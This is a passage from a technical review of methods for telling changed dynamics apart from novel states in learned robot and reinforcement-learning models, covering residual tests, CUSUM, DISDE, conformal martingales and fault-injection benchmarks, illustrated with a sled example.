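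More fault-free data would have helped with the pendulum, because the Gaussian process's own uncertainty contributed about as much to σ as the noise did. In the oscillator example, most of σ came from noise, so only better sensors would have helped. Extra data from the old dynamics can therefore make a residual test more sensitive, but they don't make an input-based score respond to changed dynamics.

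### Overconfidence in novel states

This comparison depends on the model's σ being about right. Suppose the sled's model predicted a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s at every speed. At 5 m/s with the old friction, the normalised residual would be 5, higher than the 4 that the rougher ground produces at 2 m/s. The monitor would then signal changed dynamics, although the sled had only gone faster than before.

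Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found overconfidence this large in a published world model (a learned simulator of the environment) for a four-legged robot. The model has five predictors that share part of one network. The spread among their predictions ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it was too small even for one-step predictions. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian model. Much of the shortfall arose because the software fed the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, which kept them from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

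Each predictor also outputs its own standard deviation, and this collapsed towards zero because of the training objective. The software draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the observed outcome y. On average, that penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

so any σ above zero makes it worse. Training on the Gaussian likelihood would avoid this, since the likelihood also punishes a σ that is too small. The published method doesn't use these standard deviations when it trains a policy, but a monitor that divided residuals by them would raise alarms constantly.

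Designers can correct σ afterwards. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) notes that one-step predictions from neural networks can be recalibrated. Singh rescaled the published model's spread separately for each prediction length, which restored the share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two. Alarm thresholds are usually set at two standard deviations or more, so this correction would not be enough for a monitor. Singh's measurements cover one robot, one gait and one dataset.

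A common check is to average the squared normalised residuals over time. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) describes the usual interpretation: an average well above the chi-square value means that the filter underestimates its uncertainty, and an average well below it means that the filter overestimates it. According to the paper, this interpretation fails if the software has already discarded outliers. On the rougher ground, discarding every residual above 3 would remove about 84% of the sled's readings at 2 m/s. Even if no outliers are discarded, a high average is ambiguous because changed dynamics also raise it. The check measures calibration only on runs whose dynamics are known to be unchanged, and such runs seldom include the novel states where overconfidence matters most.

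### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A single-step test is poor at catching small changes. Suppose the friction rises slightly, so the sled loses 12% of its speed per step instead of 10%. At 2 m/s, this shifts the outcome by 0.04 m/s, or 0.4 standard deviations. With a threshold that allows one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the chi-square test would take about 4,000 steps on average to catch the change, even if someone pushed the sled back to 2 m/s before every step.

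The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence. At each step it computes how much better the new dynamics p₁ explain the outcome than the old dynamics p₀, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

L = log [p₁(s′ | s, a) / p₀(s′ | s, a)]

W ← max(0, W + L)

The alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold h. For a shift of δ standard deviations, L equals δz − δ²/2, where z is positive in the direction of the shift. On average, L is −δ²/2 before the change and +δ²/2 after it.

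According to *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), Page introduced the test in 1954, and Lorden proved in 1971 that its detection delay is asymptotically optimal. The paper also explains why the total must not fall below zero. Without that floor, the sled's total would fall to about −80 over 1,000 uneventful steps, and after the friction rose it would need another 1,000 steps to return to zero.

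Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, give the two results that a designer needs. Setting h = |log α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α per step. When α is small, the worst-case expected delay is approximately

delay ≈ |log α| / D(p₁ ‖ p₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one step provides once the dynamics have changed. For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. The table applies the formula to the sled at one false alarm per 10,000 steps, for which |log α| = 9.21.

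| Speed lost per step, instead of 10% | Shift in standard deviations | Evidence per step | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 460 steps |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 115 steps |
| 30% | 4 | 8 | 1 to 2 steps |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay. A stricter false-alarm limit increases it much less. With one false alarm per million steps, the 12% case would take 173 steps instead of 115.

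The calculation treats the errors at successive steps as independent, which is wrong in a novel state. If someone repeatedly pushes the sled to 5 m/s on the old ground, an unrevised model makes the same error of 0.5 m/s every time. Each normalised residual is only 0.5, which is unremarkable on its own, but a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.4 would add about 0.12 per step and raise a false alarm in fewer than 80 steps. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues avoid this by including the correlation between the model's errors at different steps in their covariance matrix. Refitting the model also prevents the false alarm in a novel state. After one pass at 5 m/s, the Gaussian process would predict about 4.5, whereas at 2 m/s the 100 old records would keep its prediction near 1.8 for many passes.

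### Change detection in reinforcement learning

CUSUM requires the new dynamics p₁, which an agent rarely knows. Alegre and colleagues therefore keep a library of learned models, one for each set of dynamics the agent has met, and run a CUSUM comparing each with the model in use. Another CUSUM tests for dynamics that are not in the library. In place of p₁, it uses a distribution centred δ standard deviations away from the agent's latest observation, where δ is the smallest change worth detecting. For a single state variable, each step then adds ½(z² − δ²) to the total. Lorden's limit on false alarms assumes a fixed alternative distribution, so it doesn't strictly apply to one that moves with every observation.

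They tested the method on a simulated two-legged runner, with joint failures, a headwind or a new target speed as the changes. They set the threshold h to 100, equivalent to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³, and the method still detected most changes within a few steps. These short delays suggest that the changes were large, because at this threshold the formula gives a delay of 1,250 steps for a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. The method treated the headwind as the ordinary environment, which the paper attributes to the wind's small effect on the transitions. The CUSUM starts only after a warm-up period whose length depends on ensemble disagreement, so an input-based score determines when the model has enough data for its residuals to be meaningful.

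Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, detect changes without a learned dynamics model. For each combination of state, action and time step, their algorithm records which next state followed and tests whether the frequencies have shifted. A state the agent has never visited has no earlier frequencies to compare, so novelty alone cannot trigger a detection. Keeping a separate record for every combination is practical only when there are few states, though they extend the idea to larger problems with a known linear structure. They also criticise an earlier algorithm, MASTER, which infers a change from rewards that fall short of its theoretical guarantee. By their calculation, MASTER could not detect a change until the agent had completed more than 10¹⁹ episodes.

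These methods also respond to an alarm by switching models or restarting learning. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the response as a separate decision and uses detection only as a sign that the agent should be cautious about past experience.

### Monitors for world models and flying robots

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) proposes keeping an agent's world model running after training and stopping the robot when the prediction error passes a threshold. At every step, DreamerV3, a world-model agent, predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute differences between the predictions and the observations. The error rose when Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walker,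 when they tripled a gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow, and when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick.

The robot arm also shows the weakness of a raw residual. After the gear change, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball normally. A stop threshold low enough to catch the fault would have halted the arm during that grasp. Some other changes were lost in the noise of the overall average but were often visible in individual variables.

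Domberg and Schildbach interpret the prediction error as a measure of how familiar the agent is with its situation. Most of their tests, however, changed the dynamics or applied an outside force, and the raw error cannot distinguish those causes from unfamiliarity. In a simulated moon landing, a sudden push first made the craft depart from its predicted path. The craft then drifted so far to the right that the model, which had too little training data from that region, predicted an image without the craft.

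In *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*, Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026) also tested normalised residuals in real flight, using a 2.2 kg drone with a robotic arm that released a payload in mid-air. Their monitor averages the squared normalised residuals over recent steps and raises an alarm only when several variables exceed their limits together. Each row of the table summarises 10 trials.

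| Payload released | Detected within 0.5 s | Median delay | Trials with a false alarm before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 60% | 140 ms | 10% |
| 300 g | 70% | 120 ms | 0% |
| 400 g | 100% | 80 ms | 20% |
| 500 g | 100% | 60 ms | 10% |

Larger changes were easier and quicker to detect, as the delay formula predicts. With 10 trials per row, the false-alarm figures are too rough to rank.

### Checking the bound behind a safety guarantee

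An agent can also check whether the errors it observes stay within the bound that its safety guarantee assumes. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2017) describes such a check for a quadcopter that had to stay between floor and ceiling. The paper's model gives the quadcopter's vertical acceleration as a simple physical model plus an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state x. A safety controller designed to withstand the worst disturbance within a bound D(x) takes over from the learned controller at the edge of the region where it can still prevent a collision.

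The check treats the residual in acceleration as a measurement of d(x). A Gaussian process uses new measurements to update the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within D(x). If that probability drops below a set level, the safety controller takes over while the system is still well inside the supposedly safe region. Between full updates, new measurements change only the mean of the Gaussian process, but this is enough for the check because shifting the mean moves probability outside D(x).

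In one experiment, researchers switched on a fan that disturbed a quadcopter's flight, most strongly near the floor. Without the check comparing predictions with observed outcomes, the quadcopter hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the safety controller took over and kept the quadcopter out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

In another flight the air stayed the same, but the bound was too narrow because it came from a model fitted to only 10 seconds of data. The check again kept the quadcopter away from the ground, until a model fitted to 20 seconds of data gave a better bound. So the check responds in the same way to changed dynamics and to an overconfident model, and an intervention doesn't identify which one caused it. That is reasonable for a safety controller, since the guarantee fails in either case.

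### Late alarms and untried actions

The fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the first large residuals appeared while the quadcopter still had room to climb. The sled gets no such warning at the gap, because its first large residual comes from the failed crossing. Domberg and Schildbach's 16-step error is not complete until 15 steps later.

Residuals also provide no information about actions the agent hasn't taken. If the sled had a brake that nobody used, worn brake pads would not change any coasting residual. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant, meaning that the current policy produces the same distribution of trajectories with and without it. No amount of passive observation can reveal a dormant change, however sensitive the test.

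The remedy is to try the neglected actions on purpose. DARLING schedules regular episodes of random actions and uses the results only for detection. Nguyen and Huynh instead choose probes that each exercise a particular actuator, and measure how closely the residual matches the pattern that a fault there would produce. Their method found 55.5% of the faults in a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 8.5% for randomly chosen probes. In a simulated humanoid, it found only 16.5%, fewer than several competing methods. In tests with a deadline, the detection rate rose from 20% with two probes to 48% with four. For mild faults, the method's advantage in later tasks disappeared as the response to a probe approached the noise level.

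## Statistical methods for telling the two kinds of shift apart

A normalised residual separates changed dynamics from novelty only if the model's σ is about right. Several statistical methods use more evidence by comparing whole batches or streams of data from before and after deployment. They use both how often each input occurs and how large the errors on it are. Most come from supervised learning, so the input X again stands for (s, a) and the label Y for s′.

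### Dividing a rise in error into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE, a method that divides the rise in a model's average error after deployment into parts. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in training and in deployment, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error at x under the training dynamics and the deployment dynamics.

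Measuring the effect of the dynamics alone means comparing R_P with R_Q over the same inputs, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution

S(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared distribution has high density where an input is common in both datasets and zero density where either dataset lacks it. The rise in error is the sum of three differences. In the table, E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the training inputs, the shared distribution and the deployment inputs, respectively.

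| Part of the rise | Formula | Large when |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | the shared inputs already had larger errors in training |
| Changed dynamics | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | errors have grown at inputs common to both datasets |
| Novel inputs | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | errors are large at inputs that training covered thinly or not at all |

Suppose the sled now runs in three speed bands, and its training data include no fast runs.

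| Speed band | Training visits | Deployment visits | Shared distribution | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 20% | 54.5% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 20% | 40% | 45.5% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Fast | 0% | 40% | 0% | unknown | 0.50 |

The average error rises by 0.238, from 0.012 in training to 0.250 in deployment. Over the shared distribution, the training errors average 0.0145 and the deployment errors average 0.0727. Harder familiar inputs therefore account for 0.003 of the rise, changed dynamics for 0.058 and novel inputs for 0.177.

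The shared distribution can be defined in other ways. Taking the smaller of p and q, for example, gives 0.003, 0.060 and 0.175. Cai and colleagues likewise found that this choice had little effect on their conclusions.

When there are many continuous variables, the records can't easily be sorted into bands and counted, so DISDE trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from training or deployment. It weights each training record by the estimated probability that the record came from deployment, and each deployment record by the estimated probability that it came from training. These weights assume equal numbers of training and deployment records, and need a correction otherwise. For the sled's deployment records, the weights would be 0.8 in the slow band, 0.33 in the medium band and 0 in the fast band. DISDE then uses the weighted records in place of samples from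 S.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data, with shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, compared with 61% in Maryland. They had left out education as an input, and it tends to be higher in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and label, and adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In the sled example, the missing input is friction.

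In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and the model's accuracy on the general population was 66%. DISDE attributed the drop mainly to novel inputs, and adding data from all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. When older people were merely under-represented in training, DISDE attributed more of the drop to harder familiar inputs. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise the accuracy from 69% to 80%.

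The split also depends on what counts as the input. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features inside a neural network trained on satellite images. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes the features of training and deployment images hard to tell apart. That method reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels, and the model did no better overall. In a camera-based world model, an encoder trained this way could map a novel scene to familiar features, and DISDE would then attribute the resulting errors to changed dynamics.

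DISDE uses average errors, so it can miss a change in the dynamics that raises the error in some states and lowers it in others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing whether either kind of shift has caused a large drop in performance in any sizeable subgroup.

### Why nobody can split the error in unvisited states

As with the sled's error at 5 m/s on the rougher ground, the data can't show how much of the 0.177 for novel inputs comes from changed dynamics. A more common decomposition, which Singh and colleagues take as their starting point, has only two parts:

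rise = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

The first bracket is the effect of the inputs, and the rest is the effect of the dynamics. Calculating either effect requires R_P in the fast band, which nobody observed, so both results depend on a guess about its value there.

| Assumed fast-band error on the old surface | Effect of the inputs | Effect of changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.198 | 0.040 |
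| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.232 |

The same records are consistent with changed dynamics causing either 17% or 97% of the rise. Determining the share would require fast runs on the old surface, which no one can collect if the surface has changed for good. More fast runs on the new surface would only make the estimate of 0.50 more precise. DISDE avoids guessing the missing results by comparing the two dynamics only where data from both exist.

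*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) explains that no useful test can control its false-alarm rate for every possible pair of conditional distributions, because deciding whether the distributions differ at an input without samples requires extrapolation. A test therefore needs an assumption made in advance, such as a limit on how quickly the dynamics can vary from one state to the next.

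Their own test makes such an assumption explicit. It fits one function to the old data and another to the new data, each with an error bound, and reports a difference at every input where the two predictions differ by more than the sum of the two bounds. These bounds extend Chowdhury and Gopalan's βσ bound, which assumes one fixed function, by allowing each dataset to have its own fixed function.

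In the sled example, the bound is three standard deviations of the Gaussian process. At 2 m/s, the process predicts a change of −0.20 ± 0.03 m/s from the 100 old records and −0.60 ± 0.09 m/s from 10 new ones on the rougher ground. The difference of 0.40 m/s far exceeds the sum of the two bounds, 0.12 m/s, so the test classifies the shift as changed dynamics.

At 5 m/s, 10 new passes give a predicted next speed of 3.5 ± 0.09 m/s. The old data have no records at that speed and give 5.0 ± 3.0 m/s. The gap of 1.5 m/s is well within the bounds, so the test detects no change. This is correct, because the old records don't show how the sled would have behaved at that speed. Designers rarely know the constants in the bounds, and the theoretical values tend to be too cautious, so Massiani and colleagues estimate the thresholds with a bootstrap they describe as heuristic.

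### Conformal prediction and betting on p-values

Conformal prediction gives prediction intervals without assuming Gaussian noise or a correct σ. The designer sets aside some transitions for calibration and gives each a score, such as the size of its residual. The 90% interval for a new transition extends from the model's prediction by about the 90th percentile of these scores in each direction.

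The guarantee requires the calibration transitions and the new transition to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. The outcome then falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. That rate is an average over inputs, so coverage could be 95% at low speeds and much lower at high ones.

The same scores give a p-value for each new transition. This p-value is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. With 100 calibration records at 2 m/s, a sled that slows to 1.4 m/s will usually have the largest of the 101 scores, and so a p-value below 0.01.

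*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine a stream of p-values into a running test called a conformal test martingale. A simple version starts at 1 and multiplies its value by 1.5 − p for each new p-value p, so it grows when the p-values are small. If the data are exchangeable, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the multiplier averages 1, so the value doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

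With this betting rule, large changes take longer to detect than they should. The wealth grows by at most 50% at each step, so it takes 12 steps to reach 100 even when every p-value is near zero. The CUSUM test would detect the rougher ground in one or two steps, but it requires the new friction and the noise distribution as inputs.

A standard conformal martingale reacts to any departure from exchangeability, whether in the inputs or in the dynamics. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, showed how to separate the evidence when there are few possible labels. On 9,298 scanned handwritten digits, one martingale compared each image only with images of the same digit, and its wealth reached about 10⁵⁵, strong evidence that the digits' appearance had changed over the dataset. Another tracked how often each digit occurred, and the product of their wealths exceeded 10⁹³. Vovk's "concept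 shift" is a change in X given Y, because a digit causes its image. In a dynamics model the state and action come first, so the analogous test would compare transitions with the same state and action, but continuous states rarely repeat exactly.

### How WATCH labels an alarm

WATCH is designed to tolerate mild covariate shift and to explain the alarms it still raises. It runs two martingales side by side, one to monitor inputs and one to monitor errors. The input monitor uses only X and measures how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours. The error monitor uses residuals and at first gives all calibration records equal weight.

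When the input monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts weighting the calibration records by an estimate of q(x)/p(x), which it gets from a classifier, much as DISDE does. If the sled now spends more time at medium speed, medium-speed records count for more, and the error monitor compares each new residual with those from similar speeds. The diagnosis depends on the results of both monitors.

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
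|---|---|---|
| No shift | No alarm | Nothing has changed |
| Shift | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, and the weights have adapted to it |
| Shift | Alarm | Inputs too far outside the data |
| No shift | Alarm | Concept shift (changed dynamics) |

An input far outside the calibration data can receive so much weight that its 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. WATCH counts this as a failure and, by design, lowers the p-value. A novel state can therefore contribute to an alarm even if the model's prediction there is accurate.

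Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a US survey of medical spending by shifting the data towards younger and better-educated people after the 500th observation. The intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes, so the shift was harmless. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

They also changed how the labels depended on the inputs, which is a concept shift, and measured how many observations passed before an alarm. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tests directly whether the prediction intervals fail too often. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

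| Dataset | Delay with WATCH | Delay with the interval test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The standard martingale was equally fast, so the gain comes from betting on p-values, not from the weights. Under a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average time to a false alarm, WATCH needed 102 to 156 observations. On the bike data, WATCH was then no longer faster than the matching version of the interval test: it needed 156 observations and the interval test needed 154.

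The weights reduce unnecessary alarms. On mildly corrupted photographs, Prinster and colleagues counted an average of 12.2 with weights and 34.3 without, although missed alarms rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.6. Under the most severe corruption, the weighted version detected the shift faster (in 130 observations rather than 170) and was less likely to miss it.

The diagnosis has weaker support. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated it on the medical data with a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift, each tested separately. Under the rule in the table, any error alarm that follows an input shift counts as an extreme covariate shift. If a robot moves to a new but harmless part of its workspace and its gripper wears out a week later, WATCH would label the wear an extreme covariate shift. The rule would also give the wrong label if changed dynamics pushed the robot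 into new states before the error monitor reached its threshold.

### Calibrating a fixed world model for a new policy

Weighting can also correct a world model's prediction intervals after a change of policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, start from the ratio between the probability of a transition under the new policy and under the old one. If K(s′ | s, a) stands for the dynamics, and both policies face the same K, it cancels:

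q(s, a) K(s′ | s, a) / [p(s, a) K(s′ | s, a)] = q(s, a) / p(s, a)

The remaining ratio is how much more often the new policy visits the state, multiplied by how much more often it chooses the action once there. A classifier can estimate the whole ratio from states and actions alone, before any outcomes arrive.

Mittal and Gupta tested this with a published world model that predicts image features, on 192 recorded transitions of a Franka robot arm. The model's errors were larger for larger movements (rank correlation 0.82). They drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, and computed intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes.

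| Strength of the shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Effective number of calibration records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The world model was the same throughout. Under the strongest shift, a few records with large movements had most of the weight, so the 500 calibration records had an effective sample size of only 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the weighted records no longer matched the test data.

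If the dynamics change as well, K no longer cancels, and the correct weight becomes

[q(s, a) / p(s, a)] · [K_new(s′ | s, a) / K_old(s′ | s, a)]

The added factor depends on the outcome s′, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction. A classifier trained only on states and actions cannot estimate this factor, for the same reason that input-based scores miss changed dynamics. Suppose the sled keeps starting at 2 m/s but the ground gets rougher. The input distribution is unchanged, so every weight is 1 and the 90% interval remains 1.8 ± 0.16 m/s. The outcomes now centre on 1.4 m/s, and only about 1% of them fall inside the interval.

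Weighting also fails in novel states. In the three-band example, the weights are 0.25 in the slow band and 2 in the medium band, but the weight in the fast band is undefined because its denominator is zero. The old records contain no visits to the fast band, so no weighting of them can represent the 40% of new visits that occur there.

Mittal and Gupta state both conditions, and their experiment satisfied them by design. The test and calibration data came from the same pool of 192 transitions, so no state was novel and the relation between inputs and errors could not change. The result shows that the correction works when both conditions hold, but not how often they hold on a deployed robot.

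### Recording two warning signals separately

A simpler approach is to record the relevant signals separately and leave the diagnosis to an engineer. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) uses this approach for motion plans, which are sequences of actions and the states they should produce. Some of the signals measure whether the states or actions jump more abruptly than in recorded behaviour. Others measure how far the planned states differ from the predictions of a learned dynamics model, and how much five such models disagree with each other.

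To test the channels, Or used recordings of PushT, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The test used only the pusher's positions and its commanded goals. The test set had 700 normal windows of 32 transitions and 5,250 edited ones. Each edit changed only the positions or only the goals, for example by delaying the positions or reversing a run of goals.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
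| Difference from the predicted states | 0.982 |
| The same difference, scaled by ensemble spread | 0.972 |
| Largest of three scores (scaled difference, abrupt positions, abrupt goals) | 0.957 |
| Ensemble spread alone | 0.828 |
| Abrupt changes in position | 0.592 |

Taking the maximum of the signals gave a worse detector than using only the difference from the predicted states. An unusual but consistent movement can raise the maximum in a normal window, and the maximum alone doesn't show which signal produced it. *Or* therefore recommends using one score for the alarm and logging the others.

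The ranking partly reflects the design of the test. Altering one half of a matching pair creates the kind of mismatch that a dynamics model can detect, and the two edits that altered only the goals could not affect the position score. Or also notes that many windows came from the same episodes, so they were not independent, and that the log does not identify a physical cause.

The check can also miss changed dynamics because it runs before the robot moves. If the floor has become slippery, a plan made for the old floor still matches a model trained on the old floor, so neither kind of channel signals a mismatch. To detect the change, the monitor has to replace the planned states with the observed ones after the step. The difference between the model's prediction and the observed states is then an ordinary residual.

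### When each step depends on the last

Most of these methods assume independent records. Records from a robot in continuous operation are not independent, because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended, and the policy chooses actions in response to that state. This feedback affects each method differently.

DISDE's averages remain usable if the runs are long and varied, but its standard confidence intervals become too narrow because errors at nearby steps are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 between successive steps and decays geometrically as steps get further apart, 1,000 steps give about as precise an average as 53 independent ones.

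Feedback also changes how to interpret the three parts. If the sled entered the fast band only because the ground had iced over, the ice would be responsible for the whole rise of 0.238, yet DISDE would still attribute 0.058 to changed dynamics and 0.177 to novel inputs. The parts show where the errors occur and what differs there, but not why the sled reached those speeds.

Dependence between observations can break WATCH's false-alarm guarantee. Its p-values are independent only if each new observation does not depend on the order of the earlier ones, though it may depend on their values. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later version of the paper, after finding a counterexample with three binary observations. The first two are fair coin flips. The third repeats the second if the first two differ, and is another fair flip if they match. A gambler who knows the p-value of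 the second observation can gain 8.3% on average by betting on the third, even though no shift has occurred.

Physical states persist in a similar way. A coasting sled's next speed depends on its latest speed, not on the set of all its past speeds, so the condition fails. WATCH's covariate-shift test makes the stronger assumption that observations are fully independent, which Mittal and Gupta also assume for their calibration data. WATCH also stops updating its calibration set once it starts to adapt, so all later p-values depend on the same records. Its guarantee then requires either a fresh calibration set for every test point or one large enough to represent the true distribution of scores.

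If the model is accurate and the noise is independent with the same distribution everywhere, the residuals are independent even though the states are not. An unweighted conformal monitor that scores only the residuals then keeps its guarantee. It loses this guarantee in novel states, where successive errors are dependent, as they were for CUSUM.

*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to what a robot needs. At every step, the model generates one possible next state from the current state and action, and the test compares it with the observed next state. The test accumulates evidence as a gambler's wealth, as in WATCH. The designer can limit the test to a chosen region of inputs, so a robot's monitor could ignore novel states and test the dynamics only where the model has plenty of data.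 An alarm could still mean either that the dynamics had changed or that the model had always been wrong in that region, and the designer would have to rule out the second possibility with fault-free runs.

The basic version of Zheng and Zhang's test allows dependent inputs, but it requires the outcomes to be independent once all the inputs are known. A continuous run violates this requirement because each input reveals the previous outcome. If the sled starts one step at 2.0 m/s and the next at 1.8 m/s, the first step's outcome was 1.8 m/s. Single steps with a reset in between would satisfy the requirement, and Zheng and Zhang also extend the test to more general dependence. Their underlying hypothesis, that the generated and observed states have the same distribution given the current input and the past, suits a continuous run.

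The theory of Massiani and colleagues covers such runs. Each input may depend on everything that came before, as long as the outcome given that input always follows the same conditional distribution. This is the definition of fixed dynamics P(s′ | s, a), provided that s contains everything relevant about the past. An engineer could therefore compare last month's log with today's, even though the policy that produced them reacted to every outcome. The dynamics must stay fixed within each log, so a payload that changed halfway through today's run would violate the assumption.

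## Benchmarks that inject faults into simulated control tasks

In a simulator, researchers can introduce a fault at a known step and measure how well each detector responds. In most benchmarks, they train a policy, fit the detectors to fault-free runs, and then run the policy again with a fault that starts partway through. Every step after the fault begins counts as faulty, and AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate those steps from normal ones.

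### Five detectors from 2021 to 2025

The table lists five detectors in order of publication. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe the most recent.

| Detector | How it scores a step | Uses the action? |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN, by Danesh and Fern | Average distance between the observation and the values that recurrent networks predicted from past observations | No |
| PEDM, by Haider and colleagues | Distance between the next state and the closest of 1,000 samples from an ensemble's predictions | Yes |
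| DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues | How unusual 794 statistics of each state variable are over the last 10 steps | No |
| COTD, by Prashant and colleagues | How badly networks that know the previous state reconstruct the next one | No |
| DEEDEE, by Aljaafari and colleagues | How unusual two statistics of each state variable are over recent steps | No |

All five scores depend on observed outcomes, so the proof that input-based scores miss changed dynamics doesn't apply to them. DEXTER and DEEDEE make no predictions, but they use sequences of states, which contain the outcomes of earlier steps. For example, a sled that slows from 2.0 to 1.4 to 0.98 m/s has a different recent history from one that slows from 2.0 to 1.8 to 1.62 m/s. Without the action, however, these scores cannot distinguish rougher ground from braking.

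Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal runs in each of seven tasks, and 1,000 faulty runs for each of eight faults. Four faults corrupt the sensors, and the other four change the dynamics through wind from either side, altered gravity, or altered lengths, masses and engine power. Averaged over four prediction models, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for the sensor faults, depending on the task, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for the changed dynamics. The faults that were harder to detect also tended to do more damage. In LunarLander, where a craft must land safely, the average reward fell from 214 to between 124 and 186 with the sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with the changed dynamics. The detectors raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider too many for practical use.

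### PEDM and the closest sample

PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, became the standard baseline for later detectors. It trains five networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. At every step, it draws 200 samples from each network's prediction and measures the distance between the closest sample and the state the agent reaches.

Taking the closest sample is a rough form of normalisation. When the model predicts a wide spread of outcomes, one of the 1,000 samples will usually land near the true outcome, even if the average prediction is poor. For the sled at 5 m/s with the old friction, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 m/s, but the standard deviation is 1 m/s, so the closest sample would typically be within about 0.001 m/s of the outcome. At 2 m/s on the rougher ground, the standard deviation is only 0.1 m/s around a mean of 1.8 m/s, so the closest sample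 would still miss the true 1.4 m/s by about 0.08 m/s. As with the normalised residual, this works only if the predicted spread is about right.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM in four tasks with injected faults, which were heavier bodies, an outside force and three kinds of altered action. They also computed a second score, the variance of the same ensemble's predictions, which does not use the observed next state. The table gives the AUROC of both scores for severe faults.

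| Score from the same ensemble | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance from the observed next state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes after a fault. A more basic reason is that the variance is computed only from the networks' inputs, so a fault cannot affect it until the robot moves into new states as a result.

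### Faults that only show over several steps

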